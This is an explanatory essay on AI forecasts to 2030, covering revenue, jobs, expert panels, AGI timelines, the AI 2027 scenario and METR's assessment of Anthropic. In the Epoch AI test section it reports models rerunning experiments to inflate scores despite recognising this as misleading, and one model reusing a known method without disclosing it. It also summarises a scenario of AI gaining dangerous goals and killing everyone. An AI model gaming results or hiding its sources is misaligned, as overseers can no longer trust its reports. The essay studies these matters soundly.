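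### Revenue and jobs

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than their customers' productivity. Epoch AI extrapolated from a trend that the leading companies' revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030. According to IBTimes UK, the economist Jared Bernstein estimates that the industry's revenue is already just under $300 billion, although his figure probably covers more companies than Epoch AI's.

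Bernstein thinks the industry would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify its investment, including about $6 trillion planned through 2030. Goldman Sachs estimates that the largest data-centre companies need only about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even on their infrastructure. The estimates differ so much that they presumably cover different amounts of spending. Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, asked Bernstein and Furman whether the boom was a bubble. Furman was undecided, while Bernstein thought it probably was and worried that companies were increasingly borrowing to pay for it.

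AI's effect on jobs is still small. Goldman Sachs estimated earlier in 2026 that AI was replacing about 25,000 jobs a month and creating about 9,000 by making workers more productive. At that rate, the net loss over a year would be roughly 190,000 jobs, or 0.1% of the labour force. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The unemployment rate was 4% in November 2026.

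Goldman Sachs also expects AI to displace about 9% of American workers over a decade, though many would find other jobs, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). The losses may rise during recessions, as they tended to in earlier periods of automation. Furman fears that companies that lay people off in the next recession will use AI instead of hiring them back.

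## The view that AI will advance greatly by 2030 without reaching AGI

Many forecasters expect AI to improve enormously by the end of 2030 but not to reach AGI. Most of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel seems to agree, since its median date for AGI is 2050. AI has already advanced greatly in mathematics and programming, so the dispute is now about whether it will reach AGI by the end of 2030. AI still does badly at open-ended research, which is the best evidence that it won't, but it has improved quickly at hard mathematics and paid freelance work, which is the best evidence that it will.

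### Three versions of the view

People hold this view for different reasons. Some think AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, such as a way for models to learn on the job as people do. If so, today's methods will keep producing better models but not AGI, however much computing power companies buy. Others expect AI to be superhuman at some mental work but poor at tasks that most people find easy. This could happen even if AGI needs no new ideas, because some weaknesses may take longer to fix than others.

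A third group expects institutions to cause the delay. The AI-risk researcher Malcolm Murray, for example, forecasts that AI will be very capable by 2030 but that institutions will not know how to use it. This view is about AI's effects, so it could be right even if a company built AGI in 2029. If a model learned an unfamiliar job as quickly as a new employee, that would be strong evidence against the missing-idea version, but little evidence of how soon hospitals would use the model.

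Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, defined the medium term as the period after AI that already exists or that developers clearly know how to build, and before AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Baum argued that researchers had neglected this period, with some focusing on the AI that comes before it and others on the AI that comes after. By Baum's definition, the medium-run view is that the world will still be in the medium term at the end of 2030.

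Baum suggested that people concerned with present AI and people concerned with AGI both had reasons to care about the medium term. Existing AI could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, but medium-term AI might, which matters to anyone worried about autonomous weapons now. People worried about AGI should care because developers will design it during the medium term. Baum also considered that the period might be a "dead zone", too uncertain for one group and too unimportant for the other. Forecasters now neglect the period less, since several large panels have answered detailed questions about 2030.

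### The New York Times panel

In February 2026, The New York Times' *Where Is A.I. Taking Us?* (2026) published the predictions of eight people:

- Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute
- Yuval Noah Harari, a historian
- Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford
- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models
- Nick Frosst, co-founder of the AI company Cohere
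- Ajeya Cotra, who assesses AI risks at METR
- Aravind Srinivas, co-founder and head of the search company Perplexity
- Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The newspaper asked the eight people for their biggest bet about the next five years, AI's likely effect on seven fields, including programming, medicine and education, and the likelihood of AGI within ten years. It also asked whether, by 2030, AI would have significantly raised American unemployment, led to a breakthrough treatment for a major disease, or played a role in a major global security event, and whether most Americans would use AI chatbots daily. Only the chatbot question would be easy to settle, because the others depend on what counts as "significantly", "major" or a "breakthrough". Eight hand-picked people can't show what experts in general believe, so the reasons they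 gave are more useful than a count of their answers.

Marcus made the firmest prediction about AGI, that it would not arrive by the end of 2027 and most likely not by the end of 2032. He thought intelligence meant reasoning flexibly about the unfamiliar, and that language models only mimic it. Frosst thought AGI might be possible in 50 years but was unlikely in ten, because it requires abstraction, self-awareness and the ability to apply learning from one field to another. Self-awareness is an unusual requirement, since the forecasting panels define AGI only by what a model can do.

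Harari rejected the question about AGI, comparing it to defining aeroplanes as "able to fly like birds". Harari expected AI in 2035 to be far better than people in some ways and much worse in others, and saw no reason for it to develop the same mix of abilities as people. If Harari is right, AI could outperform people in finance, law and war without meeting a definition of AGI, so a forecast of no AGI would not be very reassuring. Srinivas also thought AGI was too poorly defined to spend much time on.

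Toner stated the patchy version clearly, betting that within five years AI would contribute at the cutting edge of several sciences but people still wouldn't trust it to plan their child's summer camps. Cotra, the least typical member of the panel, thought AI companies might have automated much of their own work within five years, which could make AI improve much faster. That forecast allows for AGI by about 2031, so not all eight panelists clearly held the medium-run view.

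### How the eight saw particular fields

Marcus noted in *Where is AI headed?* that all eight expected AI to have a big effect on programming. Harari reasoned that programming mostly involves manipulating information, with few physical or biological limits. Frey cited a randomised trial in which developers finished a task about 56% faster with an AI assistant. But only a third of developers trusted what such tools produced, so people still had to review the code.

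The panel was more divided about scientific research. Mitchell expected AI to affect it more slowly than many people did, because AI could not ask the right questions, plan experiments or understand data in different contexts. Srinivas was more cheerful about a similar division of labour, in which people ask the questions and AI answers them. Toner's bet implied a larger role for AI in discovery.

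In medicine, Marcus knew of little real-world use of AI beyond note-taking. He was too pessimistic, since dentists were already using software like VideaHealth's to find cavities. Frosst expected AI to save doctors time by reviewing records and spotting problems early, but thought it was "really bad at coming up with entirely new ideas". Anyone hoping it would create medicines by itself would probably be disappointed.

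Toner wanted more driverless cars because they could prevent many of the tens of thousands of American road deaths each year, but thought the cars were spreading slowly. Frosst was more excited about better routes, maintenance and traffic analysis.

Marcus expected AI to have a large effect on education but thought the effect so far had been mostly harmful, because teachers could no longer rely on term papers to test students or make them think. Frey thought that AI tutors might already be better than most human teachers, but that they also made shortcuts tempting. Frey wanted more teaching through discussion and some time without AI. Toner thought education needed a shake-up anyway. The three disagreed more about whether schools would adapt well than about how much AI would change them.

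Frey applied similar reasoning to the whole economy. AI that mainly automates existing work makes that work cheaper, as better looms made cloth cheaper, but Frey thought lasting prosperity depended on new industries.

### The argument that an idea is missing

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in more detail that today's models lack something essential. AI companies pay for custom exercises in which models practise particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People can start a job without first practising with every program they might need. Patel argued that these exercises are pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. The companies' spending suggests they expect models to remain poor at learning on the job.

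Patel saw the same problem in robotics. With very little training, people can operate today's robots remotely and do useful work, so the hardware is already good enough for many tasks. An AI that learned as people do would not need examples from a thousand homes before it could fold laundry.

One reply is that teaching a model a common skill once is cheaper than having it learn the skill separately for every customer. Patel accepted this for widely used tools such as browsers. This reply weakens the argument from spending, because a company that expected models to learn on the job in three years might still pay to teach them skills it could sell now.

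Another reply is that companies only need to build an AI that excels at AI research, and millions of copies of it could then find the missing idea. Patel thought it implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. His argument is weaker now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to prove for 167 years. But a computer can check each step of a proof, while researchers can only test a new way of learning through experiments, which are slow, expensive and sometimes misleading.

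Patel was "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term", which is close to applying Amara's law to AI in advance.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument that institutions will adopt AI slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" for even the most important technologies, including electricity and the internet. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, rather than something like a new species that will determine its own future.

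Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, which produces new methods such as language models, innovation, which turns those methods into products, and adoption, which is the decision to use them. Each has its own limit on how fast it can proceed, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society. They call this their median outcome but give no probabilities, which makes the forecast hard to score. Slow economic growth in 2030 would be only weak evidence for it, because many people who expect AGI soon also expect its effects to take a few years.

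In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor started a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. In their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they describe AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects.

Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and those who want to protect existing institutions from disruption. They think too few people take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, much as Baum thought too few people studied the medium term.

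Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where enthusiasts say superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. The researchers agree about the trials, but ask whether regulators could make testing faster, for example by allowing more of it on computers. Their forecast is less secure because the reforms they recommend would, if successful, reduce the delay institutions cause.

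OpenAI has already adopted AI very quickly. It reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, 62% more than in September. The heaviest-using tenth used at least $23,000 a day. The median respondent said they would trade 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. By contrast, the executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. OpenAI is an extreme case, since it builds the tools and much of its work is programming. But its experience suggests that an organisation can change its habits within months when AI is useful enough.

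### Two tests of AI on open-ended research

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. This gap matters most in AI research, because AI that could do all of that research might find any ideas still missing for AGI.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper describing the method. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, run the experiments and interpret the results.

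The researchers measured how much each model's method improved on a strong existing method, as a share of the human method's improvement. If the existing method scored 60 and the human one 70, a model whose method scored 61.5 would have achieved 15% of the human gain. Sol achieved 15% after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and 35% on a more generous reading. It seems to have done this by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

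Both models also exaggerated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a better score, even though their written reasoning identified this as misleading. If a useless method's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level, which could look like a discovery. People would therefore have to check all of the models' research, so the models would save them much less time.

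The human method was apparently in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score by partly recreating the method without disclosing it, while Fable 5.1 tried to use it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so the idea was hard to carry out as well as to find. Still, Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast and say that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

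The comparison was also harsh because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and many of human researchers' ideas fail. A typical researcher with the same budget who hadn't read the paper might not have matched it either.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the agents more freedom to choose what to do. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, one about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for data in tables. They gave these questions to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

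| Reviewers' score | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But they abandoned the most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of tests on small or artificial datasets. They spent less than half of their budget for running the model and finished hours early, even though the results did not meet their own standards. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents usually added caveats instead of changing the research.

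Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same failures occurred. This makes it less likely that one particular model or the software around it caused the failures.

The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But anonymous review would also have been a weak test. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. AI-written papers have passed anonymous review before, but a developer can submit many and report only the successes. If each poor paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one acceptance in twenty submissions would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

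Kapoor and Narayanan, who were on the study's core team, also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate. They recruited collaborators with other views and reported the remaining disagreements, such as whether the agents lacked creativity or had just got stuck on their early conclusions. Two papers are a very small sample, and several stronger models have come out since.

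Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), explain why even a few remaining weaknesses could matter. They use Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI speeds up a share a of the work by a factor of s, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

If AI does 80% of the work a hundred times as fast, research as a whole becomes only about 4.8 times as fast, because people still do the other 20% at the old speed. That would still fit nearly five years of research into one. If AI does 99% of the work, research becomes about 50 times as fast. We therefore can't estimate the overall speed-up from a hundredfold speed-up in some tasks without knowing how much of the work is left for people.

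### The evidence that AI may not stop short

AI has most clearly beaten sceptics' expectations in mathematics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open mathematical problems in October 2026, using an average of three hours of computing per problem. Eight months earlier, Frosst had said that AI was really bad at new ideas. Defenders of the patchy version can reply that they would expect AI to do best in mathematics.

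The Remote Labor Index is harder for people who hold this view to explain. Its best score rose about sixteenfold in just over a year, even though its freelance projects cover a wide range of work and people judge the results. If AI were improving only where a computer can check the answer, this score should have risen much more slowly. However, the projects come with a fairly clear request from a client, whereas researchers often have to work out what is worth doing.

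AI also seems to be speeding up AI research despite its poor results on whole projects. METR investigated progress inside Anthropic and estimated that AI's abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This fits Cotra's bet, and it shows that AI can bring AGI sooner without being able to produce a good paper alone.

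The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasters have given too much weight to tests like METR's time horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites internal figures from OpenAI and Google showing that AI completes much shorter tasks in everyday work than METR's tests suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied. But everyday performance is still rising quickly. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October.

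In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam also estimates that AI's self-improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest model, each improvement therefore leads to between a tenth and a fifth as much further improvement. At a fifth, the total effect is 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1.25 times the original improvement, which would speed up progress but not cause an explosion. Naam warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that this estimate could do the same.

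### Which predictions have been overtaken

| Prediction | Made by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is really bad at entirely new ideas | Frosst | Overtaken in mathematics |
| AI will affect research more slowly than many think | Mitchell | Overtaken in mathematics, open elsewhere |
| AI will work at the cutting edge of several sciences within five years | Toner | Already true of mathematics |
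| AI companies may largely automate their own work within five years | Cotra | Looks more likely than in February |
| Research needs people to ask the right questions and plan whole programmes | Mitchell | Stands |
| Driverless cars will spread slowly | Toner | Stands in most cities |
| AI will take decades to transform the economy | Narayanan and Kapoor | Stands so far |
| No AGI by the end of 2027, and probably none by the end of 2032 | Marcus | Stands |

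The predictions that failed were about what AI could do, and they did so within ten months. Predictions about adoption and economic effects have been more accurate, which fits the slow-institutions version of this view. The missing-idea version is weaker than it was in early 2026, because AI has solved many problems that seemed to need more than today's methods. The patchy version still fits the evidence well, but the AI failures that support it come mainly from a few research projects and from models that companies have already replaced.

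The first part of Marcus's forecast will be the earliest to be settled, in just under thirteen months.

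## The view that AGI arrives before 2030

Marcus expects no AGI by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work by that date. Two documents from spring 2025 contain the main arguments for such early dates. Benjamin Todd, who writes for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that the resources behind AI progress can't keep growing this fast much beyond 2030, so either AGI comes by about then or progress slows. Kokotajlo and four co-authors described how AI that automates programming could speed up AI research itself.

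### Four drivers and a deadline

Todd published the argument in March 2025 and revised it in October 2026. The current version, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, names four drivers of progress:

- Developers pretrain larger models on more data. Training compute grows about fourfold a year and better algorithms make it go about three times as far, so the effective amount grows about twelvefold.
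- They use more reinforcement learning, which teaches models to reason.
- They let models think for longer. GPT-4o could usefully think for about a minute, and o1 for the equivalent of about an hour. Todd estimates that the models behind the Navier–Stokes solution did the equivalent of a thousand years of human thinking.
- They turn models into agents by adding a memory, tools, and software that lets the model plan, act and check the results.

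Twelvefold growth each year for five years is a 12^5-fold increase, or about 250,000-fold. Todd expects a similar increase, 300,000-fold, between GPT-4 and the largest models possible in about 2028. That would match the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. Pretraining has recently grown more slowly than this, because reinforcement learning brought faster gains. But reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, so it can no longer grow much faster than the total.

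Agents can also become useful suddenly. If booking a hotel takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought agents needed another decade of work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

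The deadline is around 2030 because computing power and the number of researchers may not be able to keep growing this fast after that. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, so AI chip production can't grow much longer by displacing phone chips. Todd thinks that from 2029 the world might manage only 20% more chips a year, each 30% more efficient. Computing power would then grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year, compared with three to five in recent years. The supply of researchers is limited too. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, and the industry can't repeat that growth many times. Todd estimates that if growth in both slows sharply, two years' worth of progress will take five to seven years.

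AGI is therefore more likely to arrive in any given year before about 2030 than in any later year, unless AI brings in enough revenue to fund the chips and can do the work of the researchers the field lacks. Todd's very rough estimate is a 40% chance of AI with transformative effects within the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives somewhat later but before 2036, and 30% for everything else. These figures can move by 25 percentage points "depending on the day".

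### From tasks to jobs

Todd's deadline is a reason to expect the fastest progress before 2030, but AI could improve more by then than in the following two decades and still fall short of AGI. Todd extends two trends to argue that it won't fall short.

The first is METR's time horizon. In September 2026 the best models could do software tasks that take people about three hours, with 80% reliability. If that length doubles every four months, models will do month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks by about 2030. The second is revenue. The leading AI companies earn about $100 billion a year, and if that triples every year, they would earn about $10 trillion around 2030, nearly a tenth of today's world output. Todd thinks AI that earned so much would probably be close to AGI.

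The argument for AGI before 2030 is weakest in moving from well-defined tasks to whole jobs. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the faster trend, says that at least one of three things must be true: models can get top scores on the benchmarks without reaching AGI, the fast pace is temporary, or AGI is coming in the late 2020s. The pace has held up through 2026, so the first possibility is now the main alternative to early AGI. Todd takes it seriously. Engineers spend much of their time deciding what to build and coordinating with others. By Amdahl's law, if coding is half the job, making it ten times as fast makes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast.

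Todd replies that AI is also improving quickly at messier work, from a lower starting point. METR found similar rates of progress on the messier and less messy tasks in its set, and the Remote Labor Index also supports his claim. The failed attempts at open-ended research show how low the starting point was, which is consistent with continued progress.

The deadline is also less firm than it sounds. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the past five years, and an industry with trillions in revenue could pay for far more factories. In that case, AI could keep improving quickly after 2030 even if it hadn't reached AGI by then.

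### What the heads of AI companies have said

Todd quotes the heads of three leading companies, whose statements have mostly become more confident:

| Person | Earlier statement | Statement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025: confident that the company knows how to build AGI | July: "We are, like, in the singularity now" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025: close to powerful capabilities, in two to three years | January: if the trend continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years |
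| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Autumn 2024: as soon as ten years; January 2025: probably three to five years | June: "only a few years out now" |

Amodei's two to three years run from January 2027 to January 2028, and Hassabis's three to five from January 2028 to January 2030. The 2026 statements give nothing as easy to check. OpenAI has set itself a more specific goal, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

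These people see unreleased models, but they also need investors to believe in rapid progress. Todd thinks they are too optimistic. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, has less reason to exaggerate. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this with some consistency. By 2025 LeCun expected AGI in "several years".

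### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fictional company called OpenBrain might build superhuman AI. In mid-2025 its agents are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain then builds the world's largest data centres and trains a model with 200 times the compute of GPT-4. During 2027, AI fully automates OpenBrain's programming and then becomes superintelligent. The scenario has two endings, one where the race continues and one where people slow it down. In one of them, AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

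AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, also had a good forecasting record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted models that reason in writing, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

The title misled many readers about the forecast. In April 2025, the group considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but its median forecasts were later. For example, a forecaster might give a 5% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spread the other 50% thinly over later decades. The most likely year would be 2027, but the median would be the end of 2029, when the total probability reaches 50%.

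Kokotajlo's own median had moved to 2028 before publication, and the other writers' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it livelier, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning that only about one in five possible futures would be faster. Many of the details were even less likely. Eli Lifland, another co-author, recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group gave perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the specific way the scenario's AIs acquire dangerous goals.

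### How faster programming could lead to an intelligence explosion

The argument behind the story has three steps, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out more formally.

1. AI becomes an automated coder, able to replace a company's entire programming staff. Researchers can now try out their ideas much faster.
2. AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Once it matches the best human researcher, it is a superhuman AI researcher, and a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than do without it.
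3. These AI researchers build better AI researchers. If each round of improvement takes less time than the last, progress keeps accelerating even without more chips.

The third step depends on how quickly AI gets better at finding good ideas compared with how quickly those ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the calculations behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. If the first took six months, ten doublings would take about 19 months. In the median case of the group's December 2025 model, better research taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, so ten doublings from the same start would take 13 years. But the doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations. Whether there is an explosion at all depends on the ratio of these two rates, which nobody has measured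 directly.

The argument also has a much earlier problem, because faster programmers need not make a whole company faster. Suppose a laboratory's programmers can prepare ten experiments a week and its chips can run fifteen. If AI makes the programmers four times as fast, they can prepare forty, but the chips can still run only fifteen, so research speeds up by half. A forum discussion, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, makes the same point about Anthropic. The employees could be right about their own speed-up even if the company as a whole sped up much less.

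Research taste matters because it could relieve this bottleneck. A laboratory that chooses better experiments learns more from the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research taste on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Claude drew the conclusions. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts, so it would need about 43 hours of chip time for work that took the best expert 100. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that they were about a quarter as efficient as the experts at that time.

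That is the best evidence so far for the second step. But the researchers set the tasks, and choosing experiments for a given task is only part of research taste. Models did badly in Epoch AI's test, where they also had to come up with the idea. AI may already be better than experts at planning the next experiment but still much worse at deciding which ideas deserve a year of work.

### How the scenario compares with events

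Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. Later data raised this to about 75%, and by August the group put it at 70 to 90%.

The predictions behind the overall figure varied widely in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on the time horizon matched the curve the group had intended to publish, but was a third slower than the curve it did publish, which contained an error. Most of the predictions without numbers came true, including that agents for personal errands would struggle to find users while coding agents changed programmers'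 work.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would take about 32 months. Coding would then be fully automated around the end of 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came largely from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The whole argument depends on how much AI speeds up research, and that speedup was only 17% of the predicted amount. This was a strong objection in February. One of the scenario's writers answered that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast, which is good evidence that customers find AI useful but little evidence that it speeds up research.

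### Four revisions in a year

The group has changed its dates repeatedly, and the milestones differ from one forecast to the next.

| Forecast made | Expected date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: 2027 the most likely year, medians from 2028 to the early 2030s | |
| December 2025 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo 2029, Lifland mid-2032 | Corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | Earlier than in December | Signs of faster progress |
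| August 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | New methods, with slightly earlier results |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The December revision moved the model's date for full coding automation back by three to five years. Of the five-year delay, about two years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could automate all coding. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and it contained a bug. Slower growth in compute and staff, the computing power needed for experiments, and new estimates of other quantities each added about a year. Little of the delay was a response to events. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the change as a move from 2027 to the early 2030s, although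 2027 had never been the whole group's median.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates earlier again. That month, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, but in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that faster researchers explained the jump. Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as earlier ones, which suggested that it was simply much larger.

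In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them twice as fast, the gain over working without it is 2 − 1 = 1. Kokotajlo estimated that this gain doubled every five months and that an automated coder would make programmers 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes log2(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

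The date depends more on the assumption that the gain keeps doubling than on its starting value. In a METR study, AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by only about a year, to spring 2029.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

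The November revision rests mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. METR spent eleven weeks on internal data and interviews. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That figure includes unreleased models, and an earlier estimate that left out the newest of those models was 1.7.

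METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. This is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, on the measure that was furthest behind it in February. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

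The group then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's data on how much of its research is done by AI gives late 2027, and extrapolating the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. The median was February 2027 among runs of the group's full model that matched METR's estimate, and later among runs that also matched the smaller speed-up estimated for May.

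All the members now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will meet a higher standard, beating top human experts at virtually all tasks, by the end of 2027. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's answers imply only about a 7% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. The panel answered six months before METR's report, but the gap is too large to come from timing alone.

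Several of the methods start from the same METR estimate, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The group also could not determine why its earlier model gave less than a 4% chance to something that happened within three months. That model may also be wrong about 2027, in either direction.

### What outsiders can check

METR warns that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and may overstate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident of this and changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times. Its researchers also disagreed with each other, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

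Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and it was free to say where the missing evidence mattered. Readers can see that the index rose faster, but they largely have to trust METR on how much of the acceleration was due to AI, which the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on.

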